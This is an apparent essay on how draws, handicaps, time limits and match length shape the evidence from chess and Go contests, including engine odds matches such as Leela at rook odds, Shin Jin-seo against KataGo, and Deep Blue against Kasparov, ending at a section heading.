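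Florencio Campomanes, the president of FIDE, stopped the match in February 1985 with the score at 5–3 after five months and 40 draws. He said that it had exhausted everyone involved. The Los Angeles Times' *World Chess Championship Is Canceled* (1985) quotes Kasparov's complaint that he finally had a 25 or 30 per cent chance of winning. Kasparov needed three wins before Karpov got one, so if p was his chance of winning each decisive game, his chance of winning the match was p³, or 12.5 per cent between equal players. His estimate implies that he expected to win about two thirds of the remaining decisive games, which is plausible only if Karpov was tiring or Kasparov had improved during the match.

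By then the result depended on stamina as well as chess skill. Only one game in six had been decisive, and a first-to-six match can need up to eleven decisive games, or about 66 games at that rate. For the new match later in 1985, FIDE went back to half a point for a draw and a limit of 24 games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8th Game in Chess Series Is a Draw*. Kasparov won that match 13–11.

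### Armageddon games

Organisers who need a winner on the day often use an Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black and White gets more time as compensation. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (Anbarci and Ismail, 2022) gives an example in which White has five minutes and Black four. An Armageddon game decided a title in November 2026, when Alireza Firouzja beat Anish Giri in Budapest after each had won a set (ChessBase, *Firouzja beats Giri in Armageddon to claim Total Chess Pilot title*, 2026).

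In Armageddon, a draw counts as 0 for White and 1 for Black. If the player in the table got her usual results, she would play sharply with White and pass 25 per cent of the time, and play solidly with Black and pass 75 per cent of the time. Her real chances with Black would be lower, because an opponent for whom a draw is a loss will take more risks to avoid one. Black's draws in Armageddon are therefore better evidence of defensive skill than most draws.

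The result also depends on how well the organisers have set the clocks. Norway Chess' *Breaking Ties* (2025) reports that White took 52 per cent of the wins in the organiser's women's event and Black 48 per cent, although White won 11 of 18 games in 2025. *Norway Armageddon*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, concerns a tournament where White won 14 of the first 16 games. If the colours had equal chances, White would do that well only about once in 480 tries. When White has such an edge, a player's colour can matter more than a moderate difference in strength.

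Armageddon also changes the games before it. At Norway Chess, a tournament that plays an Armageddon game after every draw, a win at the normal pace earns three points. According to Anbarci and Ismail, a draw earns 1.5 points for the player who then wins the Armageddon game and 1 for the loser. If *q* is a player's chance of winning it, the draw value is

d = (1 + 0.5q)/3

A draw is worth 0.5 of a win to someone who always wins the Armageddon game and 0.33 to someone who always loses it. The player in the table switches styles at 0.36, so she should play solidly if she is good at Armageddon and sharply if she is very bad at it.

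Real players have noticed the incentive. Lichess' *Norway Chess Round 2* (2019) raised the possibility that the format might encourage draws, because a player who is happy to play Armageddon can aim for a draw from the start. Rogers reported in *Norway Chess* that Magnus Carlsen was leading the 2019 event after six rounds with five draws at the normal pace and five Armageddon wins.

Carlsen had used similar reasoning to defend his world title against Fabiano Caruana in 2018. The first eleven games were draws. In the twelfth and last, he offered a draw from a better position because a tied match would go to faster games, at which he was much stronger. A draw was therefore worth his chance of winning those games. If that was, say, 75 per cent, playing on made sense only if he expected at least three wins for every loss. He won the tie-break 3–0. The offer was a good decision for the match,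 but anyone who judged his strength from that game alone would underestimate it.

### Draw contempt in engines

A chess engine has to score a draw to compare it with playing on. Engines usually score positions in hundredths of a pawn and a draw as zero. Contempt is a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. In its simplest form, it lowers the score of a draw. With a contempt of 20, the engine scores a draw the same as being a fifth of a pawn behind, and repeats moves to draw only if every alternative scores lower.

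The value assigned to a draw can change an engine's choice of move. Suppose an engine can force a draw by repetition or play on with a 20 per cent chance of winning, 50 per cent of drawing and 30 per cent of losing. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, playing on is worth 0.45 on average, so the engine repeats. If a draw counts as 0.3, playing on is worth 0.35, so the engine continues. The two options are equal when a draw counts as 0.4.

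If the opponent is as strong as the engine, avoiding the draw loses 0.05 points on average. Against a weaker opponent, the engine might have a 35 per cent chance of winning, 50 per cent of drawing and 15 per cent of losing, so playing on would earn an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.50 for a draw. Contempt therefore helps when the opponent really is weaker, which is why it also matters in games where the engine gives a head start.

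A human's result also depends on the engine's contempt setting. A player who needs only draws has an easier task if the engine accepts a repetition whenever it evaluates the position as equal. High contempt makes the engine avoid draws, so a draw is better evidence that the human defended well. But the engine will also take risks that would be unsound against a strong player, which makes a human win less impressive. If organisers publish the contempt setting with the games, observers can allow for both effects.

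### When almost every game is a draw

Frequent draws make it hard to tell two strong players apart. Suppose the stronger of two engines wins three games for every one it loses. If half the games are draws, it scores 62.5 per cent, a lead of 89 Elo points. If 98 per cent are draws, it scores 50.5 per cent, a lead of about 3.5 points. Testers would need about 28 games in the first case and about 800 in the second for the expected lead to be twice its standard deviation.

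Top human players have a milder form of the same problem. Anbarci and Ismail count nine ties in fifty world championship matches, but the share over the past two decades is 42 per cent. They propose having an engine grade every move, much as Regan and colleagues did, and awarding the tie-break to the player whose errors add up to less.

Peter Leko and Kramnik, for example, tied their 2004 match, but by the engine's evaluation Leko's errors totaled 117 pawns and Kramnik's 22. A few large blunders can dominate such a total. In 2018, Carlsen's and Caruana's totals were almost equal, at 27.5 and 27.8 pawns.

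The grading rule would also have changed the players' incentives. Carlsen's draw offer in the last game gave up an advantage of about one pawn. Under the rule, that would have raised his total error for the game from 5.2 to 6.2, above Caruana's 5.9. Anbarci and Ismail argue that he would not have made the offer under their rule. They chose total error over average error because a player can lower an average by making safe moves in an already drawn position.

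Another solution, used by engine testers, is to start games from unbalanced openings. They pick positions in which White is clearly better, close to the border between a win and a draw, and have each engine play both sides so that White's advantage cancels out over the pair of games.

Suppose that from one such position the stronger engine wins 60 per cent of its games with White, the weaker engine wins 40 per cent of its games with White, and all the others are draws. The stronger engine wins the pair by 1½ to ½ when it wins with White and draws with Black, which happens 36 per cent of the time. The weaker engine does the same 16 per cent of the time, and the other 48 per cent of pairs are level. With these invented figures, testers need about 96 games instead of 800 to reach the same level of confidence.

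Unbalanced openings work much like Armageddon, since a draw is a success for Black and a failure for White. But the handicap is on the board rather than on the clock, and each engine plays with it once. In another TalkChess discussion, *armageddon in norway chess*, lkaufman (2019) suggested using Armageddon for computer events as well, with the clocks adjusted until the two sides scored about equally. A later poster in *Norway Armageddon* expected that modern engines would need huge time differences for this to work.

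The method's drawback is that it measures how well engines play positions that a good player would avoid with Black, and it gives an engine no credit for being able to avoid them.

### The case for counting draws

Holding a stronger opponent to a draw takes skill, so a rule that ignores draws discards evidence of that skill. In the earlier example of open play, a player equal to the program was about 1.5 times as likely to draw a game as a weaker player was.

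A rule that counts only wins groups draws with losses. Under this rule, the equal player fails 75 per cent of the time and the weaker one 90 per cent, a ratio of 0.83. An observer who hears only that the player "failed" would lower their estimate of her slightly, even if she drew. A rule that counts a draw as a pass groups draws with wins, and the equal player is then 1.7 times as likely to pass as the weaker one. This also loses information, but the two results it combines at least shift the observer's estimate in the same direction.

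The argument is weaker when the player chooses her style to suit the scoring rule. Ten draws behind locked pawns were almost no evidence of strength, however they are counted. Draws are better evidence when the opponent has a strong reason to avoid them and the freedom to open the position.

Counting draws matters most at the highest levels of play. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no player can beat a perfect opponent from the normal starting position, so a contest against one that counted only wins would give the best possible defender the same score as a beginner.

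## Handicap matches

A handicap gives the weaker side a head start, such as extra stones in Go or an opponent who starts without one piece in chess. Organisers use handicaps when the weaker side has almost no chance in a game on equal terms, because constant wins by one side show little about the size of the gap in skill.

A player rated 900 Elo points below a program should expect about 0.6 points from a hundred games. In ten games with no draws possible, she would lose all ten 94.5 per cent of the time. A player 1,200 points weaker than the program would lose all ten 99 per cent of the time, so a 10–0 defeat is only 1.05 times as likely for the weaker player. If both players get a head start worth 900 Elo points, the first should score 50 per cent and the second 15 per cent. A 5–5 result is then about 28 times as likely for the first player as for the second.

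The break-even handicap is the head start at which both sides score 50 per cent, and it measures the gap between them in the units of the game. Organisers can keep the same players and change the head start until the scores are level, or fix the head start and find the human rating at which people score 50 per cent. Either way, they need far fewer games than with even contests, which would take about 45 times as many games to measure a 900-point rating gap with the same precision.

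### Simplify or complicate

A head start changes which risks are worth taking. In an invented example, a Go program gains 14 points on a human over a whole game, on average. She can steer for complicated fights, where the spread of her loss is 12 points, or for calm positions, where it is 6. She wins if her head start is larger than her loss, so the pass-mark formula gives these chances:

| Head start | Wins in complicated games | Wins in calm games |
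|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 63% | 75% |
| 14 points | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 37% | 25% |

With an 18-point head start, the human player has a better chance of winning if the game stays calm, and the program has a better chance if there is a lot of fighting. With 10 points, the human benefits from fighting and the program from calm. At 14 points, the break-even handicap, the style makes no difference. A contestant who cares only about winning therefore can't shift the break-even handicap just by taking more or less risk, which makes it harder to manipulate than most pass marks.

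The human player can lower the break-even handicap by losing fewer points. If the program gains a tenth of a point on each of her 140 moves, she loses 14 points. If she fills part of the board with a long memorized sequence and has only 120 moves left to find for herself, she loses 12 points, and the break-even handicap falls to match. The program can raise it again by creating positions in which people make larger mistakes. The break-even handicap therefore measures how well each side handles a head start, as well as general strength.

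In chess, simplifying mostly means exchanging pieces. An extra knight matters more when few other pieces remain, and the side that is behind has fewer tactical tricks available once the queens are off the board.

### Smerdon against Komodo

In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon showed how well a handicap works when he played six rapid games against the chess engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. According to Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon*, Komodo's rating advantage was about 900 points, while the missing knight was worth more than three pawns. People found it hard to weigh these against each other. Three quarters of respondents to a pre-match survey expected a resounding win for the engine, and very few expected a close result.

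In the first game, Smerdon blundered back his extra knight in the opening and lost. In the second, he gave up a pawn to exchange queens and later another to exchange rooks. In the third, he gave up a strong bishop to force a queen exchange. He concluded that his best plan was to simplify the position whenever possible, even when other moves were objectively stronger.

Overnight, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster behind Komodo, changed its settings so that it avoided the French Defence, an opening that he and Smerdon thought made the human's job easier. Smerdon switched to the Stonewall Dutch, in which Black blocks the centre with pawns, and won all three remaining games with it to take the match 5–1.

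By the Elo formula, that score puts Smerdon 280 points ahead of Komodo at knight odds. Six games leave a wide margin of error, but how he won is informative. Locked pawns, which helped the master in the invented ten-game match avoid losing, helped Smerdon win because he began with an extra piece and needed only to keep it. His result was good evidence that a grandmaster with a sound plan could beat this engine at knight odds, but it did not show that the next engine would fail in the same way.

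Komodo's team discussed several changes for a future match, such as forbidding the human to castle or shuffling the pieces' starting positions. Shuffling would make a prepared opening like the Stonewall useless. It would also change what the match measured, because preparing for a particular opponent is part of a grandmaster's skill.

### Engines that allow for mistakes

An engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move when it starts a piece down, because nearly every move loses against perfect play. It may choose a quiet exchange that postpones defeat over a trap that a person would probably fall into, since its search has already found the way out of the trap.

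Leela Chess Zero, the program that Andrew Tang played in 2018, now has two ways of dealing with this. The first is WDL (win, draw, loss) contempt. Leela's neural network estimates the chance of each result, but it was trained on games between equal copies of itself. WDL contempt recalculates these chances for an opponent who is weaker by a set amount, whereas ordinary contempt lowers the value of a draw. WDL contempt shifts the chances in Leela's favour and spreads them out, since weaker players' games are less predictable. In an invented example, a forecast of no wins, 8 draws and 92 losses in a hundred games might become 18 wins, 44 draws and 38 losses.

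The second method, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), changes the search itself. The ordinary search examines a position many times and concentrates on whichever moves turn out best for the side to play. It does this for both sides, so the longer it runs, the better the replies it bases its choice on. Search-contempt still searches Leela's own moves this way. But after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it freezes the proportions in which it has examined the replies and samples all later replies in those proportions.

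Suppose Leela can set a trap that gives it an expected score of 0.9 if the opponent makes the natural reply and 0 if the opponent finds the refutation. A solid alternative is worth 0.2. In the first ten visits, the search tries the natural reply seven times and the refutation three times. Ordinary search soon finds that the refutation is better and spends almost every later visit on it, so the trap's value falls towards 0 and Leela plays the solid move. If the proportions are instead frozen at seven to three, the trap is worth 0.63 and Leela sets it. Setting the trap is the right decision unless the human would find the refutation more than 78 per cent of the time.

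Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds, where Leela starts without its queen, against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary search play worse. Leela's developers had therefore limited it to around 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. With search-contempt, extra calculation kept helping, because Leela looked further ahead while it still modelled the opponent as fallible. The change improved Leela's performance against people online by about 150 Elo points.

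According to Joshi, even the best engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Two 2024 matches reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) show how quickly this changed. In March, the Czech grandmaster David Navara took knight odds against a strong ordinary network using a contempt setting. He won six games, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster with almost the same rating, faced a network trained specially for odds. He won one game, lost six and drew seven.

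The difference came entirely from the fastest games, which gave each side three minutes plus two seconds a move. Navara scored 4½ out of 6 in them and Liang 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, those scores put Navara 191 points ahead of Leela and Liang 241 behind. At the other time limits, each man scored 2½ out of 4. The samples are small and the players were different, but the fast games suggest that new software greatly changed the break-even handicap in nine months, although human players had not become any weaker.

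The Leela team responded by giving people more time. For an eight-game match in January 2025, it offered the grandmaster Joel Benjamin an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela would search 20,000 positions for each move, which takes it almost no time. Benjamin was rated 2473 and had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue to play Kasparov in 1997.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela over the internet in a larger test at a slow time limit. Each player had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. Leela played up to 12 games at once, at blitz speed, on one home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds.

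Leela began each of the 31 rook-odds games without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its score of 22 points against opponents with an average rating of 2166 gave it a performance rating of 2321, above the 2300 rating that FIDE requires for the FIDE Master title.

The five human winners mostly won by simplifying into winning endgames, while Leela won through complicated tactics that its opponents eventually misjudged. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, a measure that compares a player's moves with an engine's choices, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. This gap is less striking than it looks because winning itself tends to raise accuracy. Once a player is clearly winning, small errors hardly change the likely result.

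Leela's performance rating was higher against better players. Against the nine titled players, it scored nine wins, five draws and three losses, for a performance rating of 2417. Its performance rating in the remaining 14 games, against untitled players, works out to roughly 2210.

Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference to Leela's assumption that its opponent is good enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition. Stronger players play on, but weaker players take the draw, which is sensible because it earns them a prize and they would probably lose if they continued. Leela then gives up half a point in a game it would usually have won.

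The results only partly support this explanation. Titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and untitled players 3 of their 14, so the weaker group did not draw more often. If Leela had won all three games that untitled players drew, its performance rating against them would still have been about 2330, almost 90 points below 2417. Many of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings, which would make Leela's results against them look too weak. Chance could account for much of the rest, since the original gap of about 210 points is less than twice its standard error.

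Handicaps in the second round depended on results in the first. Players who won at rook odds had to play the next game at knight odds, a smaller head start, and one player who lost got two-knight odds, a larger one. Judging by the number of games, only two players won at rook odds in the first round. Both then lost at knight odds.

A rule like this can reward losing on purpose. With two rounds and the same prize for every win, a player could not profit by throwing away a won game, because she would trade a certain prize for a chance at another. She could gain by giving up a draw only if two-knight odds improved her prospects by more than the draw was worth.

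The temptation to lose on purpose grows with the number of games. Suppose a player can expect 0.1 points a game at knight odds and 0.5 at two-knight odds. If she wins the first of ten games, she plays the other nine at knight odds, and if she loses it, she plays them at two-knight odds. Her expected total is 1.9 points if she wins the first game and 4.5 if she loses it. A contestant trying to score enough to pass would lose the first game deliberately, and an observer would underestimate her. Organisers can avoid this by setting every handicap in advance.

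From this evidence, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the break-even rating at slow time limits is about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds. The rook-odds estimate relies mainly on the titled players' results. The Jerusalem results gave little support to the knight-odds estimate, because Leela's only knight-odds win there over a highly rated opponent was against an International Master rated 2463. Leela should score 69 per cent against him if the true break-even rating is 2600, and 50 per cent if it is only 2463, so one win is about 1.4 times as likely under the higher figure.

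The estimates for the knight and the rook are surprisingly close. Chess books usually count a knight as three pawns and a rook as five, but those are endgame values. At the start of a game, if the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, Leela Chess Zero rates a missing knight at about 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go handicaps are easier to adjust, because players can combine extra stones with any number of compensation points for White, known as komi. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo, an open-source program by the American developer David Wu. The match marked ten years since Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo without a handicap. Ke Jie also played AlphaGo without a handicap in 2017 and lost 3–0.

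Shin chose the handicap himself, in effect estimating his own break-even point. 이 (2026) reports in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* that before the match Shin thought an even game was impossible to win, three stones would favour him, and two were worth trying.

In a two-stone handicap game, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. White also received only half a point of komi, which ruled out a draw, instead of the usual seven or so. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, estimated it at 18 to 18.5.

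The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo could have used at most 50 minutes of the second game's 4 hours and 50 minutes.

The players would complete all three games whatever the score. Shin earned 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car worth about 100 million if he won at least twice. After a win and a loss, winning the last game was therefore worth about 150 million won more to him than losing it. He had no financial reason to prefer a large victory to a narrow one.

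#### The three games

Shin lost the first game badly. On its second turn, KataGo approached a corner at an unusual distance from Shin's stone. Morse told Lantz that Shin took this as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him. Shin defended too much, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre. He resigned after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

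For the second game, Shin chose an opening that would use up as much of the board as possible. He played the "flying knife", a very long and complicated sequence that fills a corner and that professionals have studied in detail with AI. KataGo had to calculate each move, while Shin could rely largely on memory. By the end of the sequence, he still had most of his lead, and KataGo had less space left to overcome it.

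KataGo then attacked, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing. He survived a fight that AI programs normally win and finished 4½ points ahead. 羊城晚报 notes that people are at a psychological disadvantage in such positions. When a strong program starts a fight or leaves a group of stones undefended, its opponent assumes that it has already found an answer, which affects what he dares to play.

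The last game was calmer. KataGo changed its opening, and Shin answered solidly. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the two sides mostly divided up territory without a major fight. From move 80, Shin built a strong position from the top edge to the centre and turned it into territory. He kept recounting the score until the end and won by 11½ points.

By Morse's higher estimate of the head start, Shin lost about 14 points of it in the second game and 7 in the third. Morse thought Shin deliberately gave up points in the third game to simplify the rest of it, much as Smerdon gave up pawns to exchange pieces.

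#### What the win is evidence of

Professionals often take two stones from another program, FineArt, in casual online games at one minute a move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins around 90 per cent of these games. If Shin had had a 10 per cent chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would have won exactly two of three 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent if his chance had been 50 per cent. His result is about 14 times as likely under the second assumption, which is good evidence that he did much better under these conditions than professionals usually do against FineArt.

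Three games are too few to show how much better this version of KataGo is than Shin. A player with an 80 per cent chance of winning each game would win exactly two of three about as often as one with a 50 per cent chance. Two stones could be the handicap at which Shin breaks even, or it could be more than he needs.

His large margin in the third game suggests that he could have managed with a smaller head start, but both sides would have played differently with a different handicap. If he lost only 7 points on average, he would be about level with KataGo in a game without komi. Morse called that idea absurd.

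KataGo's settings are a bigger uncertainty. The program has a handicap mode, in which it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly. Its developers trained this mode by having copies that calculated more play copies that calculated less. The mode helps KataGo for much the same reason that search-contempt helps Leela. Morse told Lantz that some of these features were turned down for the match, and he thought KataGo could have won the second game with them on.

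KataGo's odd move at the start of the first game looked to him like handicap mode, and he considered such a move extremely unlikely otherwise. His account doesn't settle whether the mode was on, but the organisers could settle this by publishing the program's full settings.

KataGo's hardware was modest for a match of this importance. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists four Nvidia RTX 3090 cards, which are also sold for home computers, but the page is a machine-written news brief, so this detail is less certain than the time limits. When people ran KataGo for longer at home on the second game, it chose some different moves, which suggests that the 20-second limit had at least some effect on its choices.

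Shin won by playing good Go in a way that suited his head start, not by using the best-known trick against Go programs. Researchers had earlier found that KataGo misjudged certain ring-shaped groups of stones, which allowed much weaker players to beat it. Morse said that KataGo's developers had since trained it on those positions and that Shin did not try anything of the kind.

The match therefore shows that the world's best player can beat a superhuman program with a two-stone head start when he has hours to think and it has seconds. It does not show how large a head start he would need against KataGo at its best. In chess, training a network for odds turned Leela's heavy losses into heavy wins in fast games against grandmasters of about the same rating. A similar change to KataGo could reverse Shin's result without making the program stronger in even games. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster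 becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the head start.

The sponsors have discussed a yearly match, Morse said. The next might keep two stones but let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns and use its handicap mode. If Shin won again, they might reduce the handicap. That could help find the break-even point, but it has the same weakness as Jerusalem's second round, because a player who expects to return every year gains from not winning too easily. Shin has shown no sign of holding back, and 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as wanting to start from a worse position next time.

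### From odds to even games and other time limits

Success in odds games is a poor guide to strength in even games, for programs as well as people. In Joshi's queen-odds test, an ordinary search of 20,000 positions did worse than one of 800, although deeper search normally makes an engine stronger in even games. Joshi also had copies of Leela with search-contempt play each other in normal chess. The lower the limit at which the search froze the opponent's replies, the more often the copies chose objectively bad moves that work against weak players. Ranking these versions by their results in odds games could therefore give the reverse of their order in even games.

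Time limits also affect results, because extra time helps a person avoid the mistakes that the side giving odds relies on. The Leela Chess Zero project compared the Jerusalem games with 59 online games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most of the online games were blitz, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909.

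That is almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so the Leela Chess Zero page attributes the difference to people playing better with more time. The usual estimate of that improvement in ordinary chess is about 500 points, so the page concludes that a handicap makes thinking time more valuable.

The extra 100 points may instead come from comparing different opponents. Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem rose with the strength of the players, and the blitz opponents were far stronger than anyone there. The gap between the blitz figure and the 2417 that Leela achieved against titled players is 492 points, almost exactly the usual estimate. The Jerusalem players were also competing for prizes, unlike most people who challenge Leela online. To find out whether a head start makes time more valuable, organisers would need the same people to play for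 the same prizes at both speeds.

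## Fixed-length matches and open challenges

The number of games in a contest and the rule for when it stops also limit what its result can show. Chess organisers usually fix the number of games in advance. Suppose two equal players each win 25 per cent of their games and draw the other half. In a six-game match, each has a 39 per cent chance of winning with 3½ points or more, and the match ends level 23 per cent of the time.

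A game with these chances works like two coin tosses in which each head earns half a point. A six-game match is then twelve tosses, and a player needs at least seven heads to win it. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 924 have exactly six heads. Half of the other 3,172 have seven or more, so the player wins the match in 1,586 sequences, or 38.7 per cent of the total.

A stronger player's coin lands heads more often. If it lands heads 64 per cent of the time, she wins 41 per cent of her games, draws 46 per cent and loses 13 per cent, which makes her about 100 Elo points stronger than her opponent. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the rating gap that observers would infer from a match between equal players.

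| Games | Stronger player wins the match | Level | Weaker player wins the match | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76% | 14% | 10% | 100 points |
| 12 | 89% | 6% | 5% | 71 points |
| 24 | 97% | 2% | 2% | 50 points |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 25 points |

The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. The margins are a little narrower than Elo's general figures because half the games here are draws, which leave an even score unchanged.

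### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in New York. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. After three draws the match was level, and he lost the last game in 19 moves.

The score implies that Deep Blue was 58 Elo points stronger, with a standard deviation of about 100 points. On the coin model, a machine 100 points stronger than Kasparov would score exactly 3½ points 21 per cent of the time, an equal machine 19 per cent and a machine 100 points weaker 7 per cent. The result is moderate evidence that Deep Blue was not much weaker than Kasparov, but almost no evidence about whether it was stronger or equal. At the same scoring rate, Deep Blue would have needed about 72 games for its lead to reach twice the lead's standard deviation.

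Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis found to be a draw, and he missed a win in the fifth. If he had avoided just one of these mistakes and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If he had avoided both, he would have won 3½–2½.

Six games are enough to decide a title, but too few to estimate a rating precisely. Deep Blue was the first program to beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, and its team collected the $100,000 that Carnegie Mellon University had offered for this since 1980. The narrowest victory earned the same prize as a 6–0 score would have.

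The rules also let IBM's team change Deep Blue between games, so the six games did not test one fixed program. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. His combined score over both matches was 6½–5½, but IBM had improved the machine between them, so that score does not measure either version.

IBM declined a third match, so it alone chose when the series ended. A player who is exactly as good as the opponent and stops after winning a match has a 62 per cent chance of winning one within two six-game matches. But IBM had good reason to expect more from its 1997 machine than from the old one, so luck with repeated attempts is not the obvious explanation for its victory.

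A fixed length also affects how people play the last games. In 2006, Vladimir Kramnik played a six-game rematch against Deep Fritz, four years after their 4–4 tie. In the first five games, he overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second and drew the other four, so he trailed 3–2 with one game left. His contract gave him €500,000 for playing and another €500,000 if he won the match, but he could no longer win it. A loss in the last game would not cost him any prize money, and a win would level the match. He chose the Sicilian Defence, a more aggressive opening than he had been playing, and lost. The final score of 4–2 implies a gap of 120 Elo points, compared with 70 for the 3–2 score before that game.

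### Games played after the match is decided

Some matches continue after one side has won. FIDE normally excludes the remaining games from its ratings, but they can be more informative than the earlier ones.

In March 2016, the South Korean professional Lee Sedol played five even games of Go in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. The winner's prize was $1 million. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games, but the two sides had agreed to play all five (Google, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016).

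After the third game, Lee said he had never felt so much pressure, according to International Business Times' *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*. Yoon's *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable* (2016) reports that he expected to feel less pressure in the rest of the match. AlphaGo led the fourth game until Lee found an unexpected 78th move. The program responded with a mistake but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. Its estimate collapsed only at move 87, according to NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Lee won after 180 moves.

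Lee's win made it easier to estimate the gap between him and AlphaGo. Suppose his chance of winning each game was either 1 per cent or 10 per cent. He would lose the first three games 97 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, so a match that stopped at 3–0 would hardly have distinguished the two. Winning one game in five is about seven times as likely with a 10 per cent chance as with a 1 per cent chance. The final score of 4–1 implies a gap of about 240 Elo points, whereas a 3–0 score gives no finite estimate.

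But Lee changed how he played during the match. One commentator quoted by Google thought he had departed from his usual style in the first two games to look for a weakness in AlphaGo. Another thought he had tried varied moves at the end of the third to learn more about the program. If they were right, he spent part of the match studying AlphaGo and had a better chance of winning the fourth game than the first. An average over all five games would then understate how well he could play against the program once he knew it.

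Lee asked to play Black in the last game. He had just won with White and believed that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black, so a contestant seeking a pass would have wanted White again. Yoon writes that Lee told reporters a win with Black would be "more valuable". DeepMind agreed to let him play Black, and he lost a close game after 280 moves.

Someone who cared only about the match would have had no reason to try in the fourth game, because the match was already decided. Observers can therefore learn from such games only if they have evidence that the players were still trying. That evidence is strong for Lee, who cared about showing what he could do and said he would not exchange his one win for anything in the world.

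### Two prize challenges in 2026

In an open challenge, many people can try to beat a program, and the organiser pays the first to succeed. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who had adjusted Komodo's settings during its match with Smerdon, started two such challenges in March 2026. He describes them in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

#### Queen for knight

Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for the opponent's queenside knight. He wanted to draw attention to this version. The player had to finish the games within 16 hours, reveal their identity and have a Lichess blitz rating above 2500. Leela always had White. The rating requirement was a precaution against cheating, since Kaufman thought weaker players would almost certainly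 need a computer's help to win.

At first each side had three minutes for the whole game, or an equivalent such as two minutes plus one second a move. Many International Masters and a grandmaster played, and Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master and one of the best online blitz players, had the best result against Leela, 8 points out of 30. After three days Kaufman raised the limit to three minutes plus one second a move.

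International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower limit. The entrants included the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Keith Arkell and Jeffery Xiong, nine International Masters and the streamer Chess-Network. Two other grandmasters, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest, had played only the faster games.

Xiong, an American with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize on 18 March. His total score was 20–14, including a losing first day. If all 30 qualifying games came after that day, he played only four games on the first day and must have scored at least 18½ points out of the 30. International Master Felix Xie came second with 25–32. Drozdowski and another International Master, Vincent Rothuis, scored around 30 per cent or slightly more, and nobody else came close.

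Leela's performance at the slower limit was about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale. It was over a hundred points higher at the faster limits, but most entrants had practised at those limits before playing the slower games, so the extra second may not explain the whole difference. Kaufman concluded that exceptional grandmasters such as Xiong can beat this version at blitz, but average ones can't.

chrisw (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves little because people make too many simple blunders in it, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players would rarely play such long games for small prizes, and that cheating becomes harder to detect as the games get longer. He expected Leela's rating to be several hundred points lower at long time limits. The objection does limit what the result can show. Xiong's score is evidence about blitz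 at these odds, and his opponent won some games through simple tactics. That is a reason to state the time limit with the result, but not to ignore it.

#### What the draws were worth

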